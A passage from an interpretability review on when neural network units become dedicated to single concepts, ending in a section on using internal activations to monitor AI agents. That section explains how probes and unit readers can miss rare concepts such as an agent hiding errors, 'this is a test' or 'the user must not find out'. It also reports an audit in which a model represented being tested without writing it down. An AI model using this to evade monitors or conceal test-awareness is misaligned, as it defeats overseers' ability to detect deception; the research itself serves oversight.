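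There is better evidence that experts as a whole have narrow roles. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts, and most descriptions predicted fairly well which texts would strongly activate the expert. One expert mainly closed brackets in formulas, and another responded to the administrative geography of Iran. New sentences written to match an expert's description usually activated it. But an expert contains hundreds or thousands of units, and it can have a narrow role even if every unit in it responds to several concepts.

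### The cost in capability

Limiting active units is affordable in small models. The sparse model with 8,192 units per layer had the same loss as an unrestricted one with 1,024, so it needed eight times as many units to predict text equally well. Across 35 models of different widths and limits, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss was roughly

$$1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $K$ is the number of active units and the layer has $256M$ units in total. Halving $K$ raises the loss by about 1%, and making the layer 1.3 times as wide makes up for it. Going from 64 active units to eight therefore takes about 2.3 times the width.

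Korznikov and colleagues conclude that moderate increases in width can offset extreme sparsity. But the factor of 2.3 applies to tightening an existing limit on active units, and their comparison with an unrestricted model gives a factor of eight. Very wide layers also waste units, since 23% were almost never used in a layer with 16,384 units and eight active at a time, compared with 3.5% in the main model. All 35 models started from the same random seed and were trained only on simple stories, so it is unknown whether the formula holds for larger models.

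Limiting connections takes far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On one common chip, the circuits designed for dense blocks are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones. Training also wastes computation because the optimiser still calculates updates for all the weights that end up as zero.

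When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models had a lower loss and smaller circuits. But they could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

Of the three limits, sparse routing is the only one that large models already use, because mixture-of-experts models save computation. In Chaudhari and colleagues' toy models, dividing a fixed number of dimensions among experts raised the loss, but adding experts while keeping the active part the same size lowered it. The evidence that sparse routing produces dedicated units is weaker than the evidence for the other two limits.

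Gao and colleagues suggest combining the approaches in weight-sparse mixture-of-experts models. They also tried to explain a dense model with a sparse one by training the two together with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. If this method works for larger models, developers could keep the efficient dense model and train a sparse one only for the behaviours they most need to understand.

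## Distance from the output layer in deep networks

Gale, Martin and Bowers predicted that the hidden layers just below a classifier's output layer would not have dedicated units, because the output layer already has one for every answer. One might instead expect dedicated units in those layers because they help produce the answers, and the last hidden layer was in fact the most selective in Martin's four-layer networks.

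Neither expectation follows directly from how training works. Suppose the output units have no activation function and training minimises the squared error. Let $h$ be the last hidden layer's activations, $W$ the output weights and $y$ the one-hot target. If a rotation $Q$ turns each target into a pattern over all the output units, and the output weights rotate with it, then

$$\lVert QWh-Qy\rVert^2=\lVert Wh-y\rVert^2.$$

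When the output is localist, the error and the corrections that reach the hidden layers are the same, so there is no reason to expect those layers to learn a different code. The argument doesn't fully cover ordinary classifiers, which convert their outputs to probabilities, but it shows that a localist output need not make the layer below it localist.

### Units at different depths in image networks

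*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Each unit in these layers applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its responses form a map. People briefly described the image patches that activated each unit most, and other people checked the descriptions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) sorted the units with confirmed descriptions by type.

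| Layer | Units with a confirmed description | Colours, textures and materials | Objects and their parts | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 100 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 110 | 122 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 100 | 144 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 43 | 130 | 21 |

The share of describable units rises from the second layer on, but what they detect changes much more. The fifth layer has six times as many units for objects and parts as for scenes, whereas it should mostly detect scenes if units became dedicated to single concepts because the output units are. However, there are two more hidden layers before the output, and these could contain scene units. The descriptions also cover only each unit's strongest responses, a limitation that made another AlexNet unit look like a butterfly detector.

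Bau and colleagues automated the test with images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. They divided the area where a unit's response overlapped a concept by the total area covered by either or both, and counted the unit as a detector if the result exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since an overlap of 8% is enough when the two areas are the same size. People accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, where the available colours and textures described few units well. Counts of detectors by layer therefore partly reflect which concepts the researchers had labels for.

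The concepts did align with individual units, however. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the fifth layer, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They also retrained the layers above it, and the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The later layers evidently didn't need dedicated units in the fifth layer to reach nearly the same accuracy, so the requirements of the output don't explain why those units were there.

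Some other networks don't show the same rise with depth. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), people judged units from several image networks, and a layer's position poorly predicted how interpretable its units were. However, training on very large data sets may have made later layers more interpretable and early ones less so.

### Neural collapse

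Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the last hidden layer itself. They trained three kinds of network on seven image data sets, and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The activations for all the images in a class gradually converged on one pattern, the class mean. Once the researchers had subtracted the overall average, the $C$ class means had nearly equal lengths, and the angle $\theta$ between any two of them approached

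$$\cos\theta=-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

The angle between any two class means, measured from the overall mean, is about 96 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 for 1,000. The output weights for each class also came to point in the same direction as that class's mean. Papyan and colleagues call this pattern neural collapse.

Neural collapse gives each class its own direction, but its definition still holds if all the directions are rotated together, so none has to line up with a unit. A ReLU restricts the possible arrangements because its outputs can't be negative. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) proves that if a network could choose any nonnegative activations for its training images, and all classes were equally common, the best class means would be at right angles. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) finds the same arrangement in two-layer ReLU networks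 trained on a restricted type of data, and notes that subtracting the overall average turns it into the one Papyan and colleagues observed. Because nonnegative patterns at right angles share no active units, complete collapse after a ReLU would give every class its own units.

Neural collapse that is nearly complete need not give each class its own units. Suppose a layer has 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, the sizes in the image classifier ResNet50, and each class activates a random 5% of the units. Each unit then responds to about 50 classes. Yet after subtracting the average of the class means, nearly all the angles between them are within four degrees of the angle under complete collapse. Measuring angles can therefore hardly distinguish this code from one with dedicated units.

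Some units in ResNet50's last hidden layer respond to more than one concept. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) took the 100 images that activated a unit most, calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed to each response, and grouped the images by these contributions. For unit 1929, one group showed lipstick and the other wild boars. Both are among the network's 1,000 output classes, so the unit isn't dedicated to either, even though it is one step from the output. Other units seemed to detect one thing, such as lines or the structure of coral.

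Some of the apparent mixing of concepts in a unit may depend on how its inputs are described. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite unit 1506 as polysemantic because it responds to clock faces, tall birds and combination locks. Dreyer and colleagues describe its two groups of inputs as white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, and consider them related. A unit that detects white marks on a dark background would look polysemantic if its inputs were classified only by object category. Lipstick and boars, however, have no obvious shared description of this kind.

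Dreyer and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate different degrees of mixing, so these units don't show how common mixing is. They also don't contradict the theorems, which describe ideal solutions for training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that in a ResNet18 trained on photographs in ten categories, the collapse did not carry over to test images. A unit dedicated to one class during training could therefore still give mixed responses to new images.

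### Early and middle layers of language models

A language model can't have a separate unit in its last hidden layer for every token it can output. GPT-2 medium has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but only 4,096 MLP units per layer, or about one for every twelve tokens.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes for more than 100 concepts on seven Pythia models, limiting how many units each probe could use. Many units in early layers seemed to detect compound words almost perfectly until the team checked them on a wider range of text. One unit responded to "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 strongest responses in a sample of 10 billion tokens were to part of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

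Word pairs are well suited to sharing units because only one pair can end at each position in a text, so a unit never has to represent two pairs at once. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also has 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many for each to have its own unit.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the weights to argue that units in early layers share concepts. Units that share many concepts in toy models tend to have large incoming weights and strongly negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found that both were much more pronounced in the first quarter of the layers in the networks they studied. But Jermyn and colleagues' dedicated units also had negative biases, so the responses to unrelated phrases are better evidence of sharing.

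In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found units that were active almost exclusively in one context, such as French text, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One unit responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other languages that use the same keyword. Removing a French unit from the smallest model raised its loss on French by 8%, with little effect elsewhere. Removing one from the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2%. They suggest that a context gets its own unit because it matters for so many predictions, and because several contexts can apply at once, which makes it harder for them to share units.

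The researchers don't claim to have proved that these units are dedicated to a single concept. The French unit also responded to French names in text written in other languages, and a random sample of text could easily miss a second concept that appears rarely. Another unit seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers and had an F1 above 0.95 in a probe, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity, and section headings accounted for the rest.

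### Late layers of language models

Units that reappear in separately trained models are less likely to be accidents of the starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different starting weights. They looked for units whose activations on 100 million tokens correlated strongly with those of a unit in each other copy, and subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the units of a layer. Only 1,253 of 98,304 units passed their threshold. Most of these had a clear interpretation, and their type depended on depth:

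- Units for a single word or part of a word were mostly in the first two layers.
- Units that responded to the previous token, for example to a comma, were most common in layers 4 to 6.
- Units for grammatical features such as plurals and negation appeared throughout the model.
- Most of the recurring units in the later layers raised or lowered the probability of a group of output tokens.

The researchers identified the last type by multiplying each unit's outgoing weights by the output matrix, which gives the unit's direct effect on every token. One unit raised the probability of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years, and another lowered the probability of tokens containing an opening bracket. Units that raise probabilities became more common from about halfway through the model, but the balance shifted sharply towards units that lower them just before the output. This pattern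 appeared in all five copies and in larger Pythia models. The units that lower probabilities were most active when one of the tokens they suppress did come next, so they probably correct overconfident predictions.

This is the best evidence that language models have specialised units near the output. But each unit affects a group of tokens rather than a single answer, and several units often affect the same group. A unit that consistently promotes one kind of token, such as years, may also do so in many unrelated situations. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five newly trained models, found that units recurring across the models appeared early in training and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% were still present at later stages. Removing them clearly harmed the models' predictions, and removing those in the first layer had a disproportionate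 effect.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tracked a related indicator, vocabulary kurtosis, through training. It is high when a unit strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, it started close to the value for random weights, rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. It was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers, and other model families had similar profiles.

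To check that the measure reflects single concepts, Avrahamy and colleagues tested it on units that an earlier study had linked to specific concepts. The typical linked unit scored higher than 90% of random units from the same layers in one model and 95% in another. But the linked units were already known for promoting related tokens, so the check is partly circular. The measure also favours layers that write directly to the output. A unit that detects French, and whose output later layers use, might score low however dedicated it is. The steep rise in scores during training shows that models learn this structure, but the differences between layers are weak evidence that early units are less dedicated.

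Arora and colleagues traced which units a model uses, whatever their depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP units were enough to choose between singular and plural verbs almost as well as the whole model when all other units were held at their average activation. Circuits built from components of the MLP's output to the residual stream, which has no privileged axes, needed about 100 times as many components.

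They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 influential units, they picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. Units for Dallas were in layers 0 and 5, and units for Texas were in layers 6 and 21. Units that prompted the model to name a capital were in layers 17 to 23, and those that favoured "Austin" were in the last two layers, 30 and 31. Changing one unit in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of 50 similar questions.

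So even in a dense model, a single unit well before the output can control an identifiable step. However, the researchers chose the 23 units by hand, and the "Austin" unit in one of the two layers nearest the output was described as "words ending in 'un'", which is a narrow role but not specific to Austin.

### What depth confounds

Deeper layers are nearer the output, but they also tend to represent more abstract concepts, and a different number of concepts may compete for their units. The word pairs and contexts in Pythia differ in all three ways. Contexts appear closer to the output than word pairs, are more abstract, and are far fewer than the billions of word pairs.

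The first layers of GPT-2 help to separate the effects of depth, abstraction and the number of concepts. Many units there respond to a single word, although words are even less abstract than word pairs and these layers are the farthest from the output. The number of concepts can explain why words get units and pairs don't, since there are thousands of times more pairs than words, but depth and abstraction can't. The comparison is imperfect because the evidence on pairs comes from Pythia, and because a pair is also rarer than the words in it.

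To isolate the effect of distance from the output, researchers could train two networks that differ only in whether they end at layer 6 or layer 12, then compare layer 6 in both. They should count dedicated units only for concepts that a probe on the whole layer recovers equally well in both networks, because layer 6 might represent more abstract concepts when it is the last hidden layer. Bau and colleagues came close to this experiment when they removed AlexNet's later hidden layers and connected the fifth layer directly to the output. That layer gained many concept detectors, but they had also tripled its width.

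Testing the effect of abstraction requires keeping the layer fixed and changing the task. Bau and colleagues examined the fifth layer of AlexNets trained on many different tasks. Networks trained without human labels, for example to put video frames in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and a network that learned to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors. The task therefore affects which concepts get units at a given depth, but these tasks also differ in how many concepts they require and how often each occurs. A cleaner test would train one network to name ten textures and another to name ten kinds of scene, all equally common, and count the units in each layer dedicated to those textures or scenes.

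The obvious way to test the effect of the number of competing concepts is to widen one layer and leave everything else unchanged. When Bau and colleagues widened the fifth layer further, from 768 units to 1,024 and 2,048, the number of concepts with a detector barely rose. The layer may already have had a unit for every labelled concept useful for recognising scenes, in which case the number of units was no longer the limit.

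In Pythia, larger models concentrated programming languages and facts about people in fewer units, but compound words stayed about as spread out as in smaller models. Layer width rises only from 2,048 to 16,384 units across these models, which is a negligible increase compared with billions of word pairs. Limiting the number of pairs would be more informative. If a model learned an artificial language with only 500 meaningful word pairs, 2,048 units would be plenty. If its early layers still spread each pair over many units, competition for units would not be the reason.

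## What this predicts for monitoring AI agents

An AI agent takes many actions in a row to reach a goal. Someone monitoring it would like to know how it represents its situation, which goal it is pursuing and what it will do next. If each of these had its own units, the monitor could read them directly. Researchers have found such units in a few small game-playing agents. Today's general-purpose agents run on large language models, so it matters whether the same causes produce such units there.

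### Dedicated units in game-playing agents

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag, in which a team scores by carrying the other team's flag back to its own base. The agents received only the game's pixels and points. Each had two LSTM networks, one updating at every step and one more slowly, and an external memory it could read and write.

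The researchers recorded an agent's activations over 100 games and looked for units that matched facts about the game. A unit passed if a single threshold on its activation correctly showed whether a fact was true at more than 97% of 450,000 steps. The agent had four highly selective units, including one that was active only when a teammate held the flag. After 45,000 training games, the agent had spread this kind of knowledge over many units, but by about 200,000 games the researchers could read it from a single unit.

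The 97% criterion is less strict than it sounds. If a teammate holds the flag in 10% of steps, a unit could miss nearly 30% of those steps and still pass. Each game has 4,500 steps, so a unit that only just passed would be wrong on almost 135 of them.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal instead of a fact in a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. Halfway through the network's 15 convolutional layers there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of units that apply the same weights at different places in the maze. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese by looking at the activations.

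They then replaced the activations of these channels with ones from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 units to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

Plans are the most useful thing for a monitor to read, and the best evidence on them comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with three recurrent convolutional layers of 32 channels each, which run three times before every move. They trained a probe to predict, from the 32 activations at each square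 of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, and another to predict from which side the agent would next step onto it.

The probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. To test whether the agent used this information, the researchers added the probes' directions to its activations to try to make it take a longer route than usual. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions.

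Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of a similar agent by hand and found that many can be read directly, so probes aren't needed for this (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025).

| What the channel represents | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| The next move only | 8 |
| Moves in several directions | 29 |
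| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

Thirty-eight channels each stand for a single direction, but even in this small agent, more than 38 others combine several directions or have no clear meaning.

To find out which channels stored the plan, the researchers erased what channels had kept from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 channels for future moves reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing it to a random 37 of those channels reduced the rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels outside that group. The main patterns also appeared in four other agents trained from different random seeds.

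### Which causes fit these agents

Part of the localist code in the maze and Sokoban agents comes from the architecture. A convolutional layer gives every location its own units, so the network doesn't have to learn to keep locations apart. Bush and colleagues' probes hardly improved when they were also given the activations for the eight neighbouring squares, which suggests that the Sokoban agent stored information about each square in that square's own units. Training only had to divide the concepts at each location among the channels.

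There are few such concepts. For each square in Sokoban, the network needs to represent four directions for boxes and four for the agent. That makes 8 concepts, or perhaps 16 if it distinguishes moves due soon from moves due later, and each layer has 32 channels. Capture the flag also has few facts that matter for almost every decision. In the toy model of feature superposition, the concepts that get their own dimension are the common and important ones.

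Having enough units makes dedicated units possible, but it doesn't make them more likely than a rotated code. One likely reason for dedicated units in the recurrent agents is that each LSTM unit has its own gates, as in the language models with long-range units.

The Sokoban agent also provides some support for the memory-load argument. For example, one box may have to cross a square going right, and another may have to cross it later going down. If both plans used the same units, the agent could confuse them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent has separate channels for short-term and long-term plans. The long-term channel for the second push is active well in advance, and the short-term one becomes active only after the first push is done. Among the short-term channels, those for the most active direction suppress those for the others. When the researchers removed the suppressing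 connections between two directions, two competing routes stayed active at once.

One would expect a network to keep several items apart this way, but that doesn't show that the need to keep them apart produced the channels. To test that, researchers could train otherwise identical agents on levels with one, two or four boxes and count the channels dedicated to a single direction.

Memory can't explain the other two cases so easily. The maze network has no memory of earlier steps, yet it has cheese channels. In capture the flag, the screen shows the status of the flags, so the agent doesn't have to remember it. One unit represented whether an opponent held a flag. It was sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag at one moment and to the on-screen display shortly afterwards. A simpler agent had two highly selective units instead of four, but it also had different rewards, training partners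 and memory, so we can't tell from this comparison why it had fewer.

### Predictions for other designs

None of these agents closely resembles a large language model. The predictions below are inferences from the causes examined in earlier sections, not findings about these designs.

**State-space models** replace the transformer's growing record of the text with a state of fixed size. In a common version, each coordinate $i$ of the state fades at its own rate:

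$$h_{i,t} = a_i h_{i,t-1} + u_{i,t},$$

where $u_{i,t}$ is the new input. Suppose the model stores a fact equally in two coordinates, one with $a = 0.99$ and the other with $a = 0.5$. After ten tokens, the stored pattern (1, 1) has become about (0.90, 0.001), which points in a different direction. Facts that have to last should therefore collect in the slow coordinates. But two coordinates with the same rate fade together, and a rotated code survives in them as well as a dedicated one. This makes it likely that the state is organised by how long facts must last, and not necessarily by concept.

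In many such models the rate also depends on the input, so it works like an LSTM's forget gate. When an open quotation and an open bracket end at different times, the model can more easily clear one and keep the other if they are stored in different coordinates. This advantage is lost within any group of coordinates that share a single rate. Hybrid models, which add some attention layers, can look up earlier tokens directly, so they may need to store less in their state.

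**Looped transformers** run the residual stream through the same layers several times. With 4,000 MLP units per layer, 12 layers used four times have 48,000 units, while an ordinary 48-layer model has 192,000. If each pass does a different job, more concepts have to share each unit, and a unit could mean one thing on the first pass and another on the fourth. This needn't happen if every pass repeats the same job. The Sokoban agent's layers also run repeatedly, and they seem to refine one plan. Bush and colleagues trained their probes only on activations from the last of the three runs before each move, and the same probes became more accurate over 15 extra runs.

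**Reasoning in hidden states** means that a model feeds its own activations back in as the next input instead of writing a word. Activations can hold several options at once, while a word commits the model to one, so the memory-load argument would predict dedicated units. But that argument has weak support, and if the activations come from the residual stream, no privileged axes favour single coordinates. Intermediate results therefore seem more likely to be readable as directions than as dedicated units.

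**Persistent memory** can consist of separate slots, each holding a list of activations. Items in different slots don't blend, which removes one reason for dedicated units within each list. A monitor can also read which memories the agent retrieves. By the end of training, for example, the capture-the-flag agent mostly recalled memories it had formed at the entrances to the two bases.

The most important prediction for safety, by the toy model's reasoning, is that rare concepts are among the least likely to get their own units. A monitor is likely to look for such concepts, for example "this is a test" or "the user must not find out", which matter in few situations and compete with a huge number of others. The flag unit is a poor precedent because the agent constantly used the fact it represents. Training could change this if it made such situations common and important.

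| Design or condition | Inferred effect | Evidence for the cause | What would refute the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit has its own gate or rate of decay | Long-lasting facts more often get their own units | Moderate: LSTM language models and the Sokoban agents, but no controlled comparison | State-space models with shared rates have just as many dedicated units |
| The same layers run in a loop | More sharing of MLP units if the passes do different jobs | Strong in toy models, untested by the agent studies | Looped models have equally selective units at the same loss and the same amount of computation |
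| Hidden-state reasoning | Intermediate results lie along directions, not coordinates | Moderate for the lack of privileged axes, weak for the effect of memory load | Single coordinates reveal intermediate results as well as probes do |
| Memory in separate slots | Little or no increase in dedicated units | Weak: mostly an argument about blending | Adding slots, with nothing else changed, produces many more dedicated units |
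| Mixture of experts | Perhaps more dedicated units, each covering only part of a concept's occurrences | Weak: the selection of probes may explain Herbst and colleagues' results | The advantage disappears when all probes see the same tokens |
| A limit on active units | More readable units, but more missed occurrences | Strong in a small language model | A large model of equal width gains nothing from the limit |
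| The concept is rare in training | The concept shares its units | Strong in toy models, indirect in language models | Making a concept rarer, with its importance unchanged, leaves its dedicated unit intact |

### What a monitor needs

A monitor doesn't need each concept to have its own unit, because a probe can read any direction, as in the earlier example of two rotated concepts. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead before anyone had identified the individual channels.

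Knowing the right units helps more when the aim is to change what the agent does. The 2025 Sokoban study tested ways to make the agent choose a different move at 10,000 points in various games. For pushing boxes, editing the relevant channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and editing along a probe's direction succeeded 82.5% of the time, a small difference given the margins of error. For the agent's own movements, editing channels succeeded 53.2% of the time and editing along a probe's direction 20.7%. The researchers explain this by noting that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which can improve a prediction even though changing those channels has no effect.

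The Sokoban channels also differ in how far ahead they predict. The next-move channels predict the next move almost perfectly but are not useful for predicting later ones. Short-term channels are informative for up to about ten steps, and long-term channels for longer. A monitor that must stop an action before the agent commits to it would need the long-term channels, even if they are less reliable.

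Researchers who find a dedicated unit for a concept may have missed others. Mini and colleagues scored how likely the maze agent was to go straight to a square they had chosen. Editing one cheese channel gave an average score of 0.647 in small mazes, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese had a stronger effect than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that the researchers hadn't found. Similarly, researchers could remove the sentiment neuron without removing the model's information about sentiment.

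An inactive unit is weak evidence that a concept is absent, because other units may represent the same concept in other contexts. Suppose one unit responds when an agent hides an error in code, another when it does so in emails, and a third in spreadsheets. If the three cases are equally common, a monitor that checks only the first unit will miss two thirds of the hidden errors, even if that unit never gives a false alarm. A unit can also be inactive because the model limits the number of active units and others responded more strongly, or, in a mixture of experts, because the router sent the token to a different expert.

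A label can also stop being correct when the agent enters an unfamiliar situation. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner of the maze. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a project on the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer mean "go up", "go right" and so on. Following these channels leads to the cheese when it is in its usual corner, but often still leads to that corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

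The channels halfway through the network, by contrast, detect the cheese anywhere in the maze. This makes sense if a convolutional detector learned in one corner also works in the others, while the agent's choice of where to go remains tied to the original corner. A monitor that read only the halfway channels would locate the cheese correctly but could wrongly predict that the agent was going there. Labelling the last layer "path to the cheese" on the basis of training mazes would lead to a similar mistake. To catch such mistakes, researchers have to test labels in situations where the possible meanings predict different activations.

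When the events a monitor looks for are rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it is accurate. Rare categories caused the same problem for AlexNet's butterfly unit, and it affects monitors that read directions as well as those that read units. If an agent takes 100,000 steps and hides an error in 10 of them, a probe that catches 99% of the errors and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other steps will raise about 1,000 false alarms and about 10 correct ones.

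In recurrent and looped models, the direction that represents a concept may also change from step to step, as it does in the linear memory networks described earlier. A monitor would then need to check its probes at several delays. The same probes could read the Sokoban agent's plan throughout, but this may not hold for other designs.

### Finding directions in a dense model

Most of the concepts a monitor needs will probably not have units of their own in a dense language model. If someone already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples, a probe is the simplest way to detect it. The other methods are mainly useful for finding concepts nobody has labelled.

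Sparse autoencoders do this by learning a dictionary of directions. Their main weakness is that they only approximate a model's activations, so the part they leave out may contain something the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues also found, in their model with known units, that sparse autoencoders can miss the true directions even when the approximation is good.

#### Splitting units after training

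*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids the approximation by splitting the model's own units. It groups a unit's strongest responses by what each unit in the previous layer contributed, as Dreyer and colleagues did with ResNet50, but then gives each group its own subunit. If a connection matters mostly for one group, that group's subunit gets the connection's whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share the weight.

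Suppose a unit in an image network responds to both dogs and oceans, and computes

$$2 \times \text{fur} + 3 \times \text{waves} + 1 \times \text{brightness}.$$

The method could split the unit into a dog subunit, $2 \times \text{fur} + 0.5 \times \text{brightness}$, and an ocean subunit, $3 \times \text{waves} + 0.5 \times \text{brightness}$. Their sum always equals the original unit's output, so the rest of the network behaves as before. But the subunits aren't perfectly selective. For a bright picture of a dog, with fur and brightness at 1 and waves at 0, the dog subunit outputs 2.5 and the ocean subunit still outputs 0.5.

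Bağcı and colleagues compared their method with several dictionaries on DINOv2, a widely used image model. The first two scores in the table measure how similar a unit's top images are and how well a one-concept label predicts the unit's responses to all images. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses the method's reconstruction instead of the original activations.

| Method | Similarity of top images | Label predicts responses | Accuracy |
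|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit dictionary | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal dictionary | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

DUNE's advantage in the middle column is small, but unlike the dictionaries, it doesn't lose accuracy. The researchers could also remove a concept such as cake from an image-captioning model's captions by suppressing the DUNE subunits linked to it. This changed the rest of the caption less than the same intervention with dictionaries did.

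The method assigns each connection to one subunit or another, so it can't create a new direction in the previous layer. Suppose two units in that layer, $u_1$ and $u_2$, respond to dogs with (0.8, 0.6) and to oceans with (0.6, 0.8), and the unit to be split adds their activations. The best available split gives one connection to each subunit. The dog subunit then has activation 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for oceans, which hardly separates them. A probe can use $4u_1 - 3u_2$, which is 1.4 for dogs and 0 for oceans. Splitting should therefore work best when the previous layer is already fairly selective.

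Duplicate subunits are a bigger problem for a monitor. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits of many different units can represent the same concept, because the method splits every unit separately. They could merge or remove the duplicates, but the result would no longer match the original network exactly. The method also finds only concepts that appear among a unit's strongest responses to the chosen data, so if the data contain no examples of an agent hiding an error, no subunit will be labelled for it.

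#### Whether the units need untangling

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that dictionaries are mostly unnecessary because researchers can already understand most units in dense models. His main example is InceptionV1, an older image network. Researchers could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer, but he reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret.

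If this holds up, a shortage of units can't fully explain the original network's mixed units, since the improved network was no larger. It would also be good news for monitoring. But a unit can be easy to interpret without being dedicated to a concept. A unit that responds to everything round and shiny has an obvious meaning, but a monitor can't use it to tell a coin from a button. Evidence from language models is also less encouraging. One Pythia unit responded to "prime factors" and to pieces of German words, and it is hard to see what those have in common.

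#### Translating activations into words

Another approach is to translate a whole pattern of activations into words, which doesn't require each concept to have its own unit. The Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, does this with one linear map per layer. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text to estimate which words a layer's activations make the model more likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by discarding groups of positions that gave poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version better revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

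A lens of this kind can produce only single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write full descriptions. One copy of the model turns a pattern from the residual stream into text, and another reconstructs the pattern from the text alone. Training rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original. The method can therefore describe a concept that nobody thought to look for.

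The researchers used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't write this down. The concept of being tested is rare, so it seems unlikely to have a dedicated unit.

However, training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the descriptions are true. The two copies could come to use a phrase as a code for some pattern even if the phrase would mislead a human reader. A description might also include a plausible detail that the reconstruction doesn't depend on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. They report that the descriptions became more informative during training, although nothing in the training directly required this.

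Interest in these tools has grown partly because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. His team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

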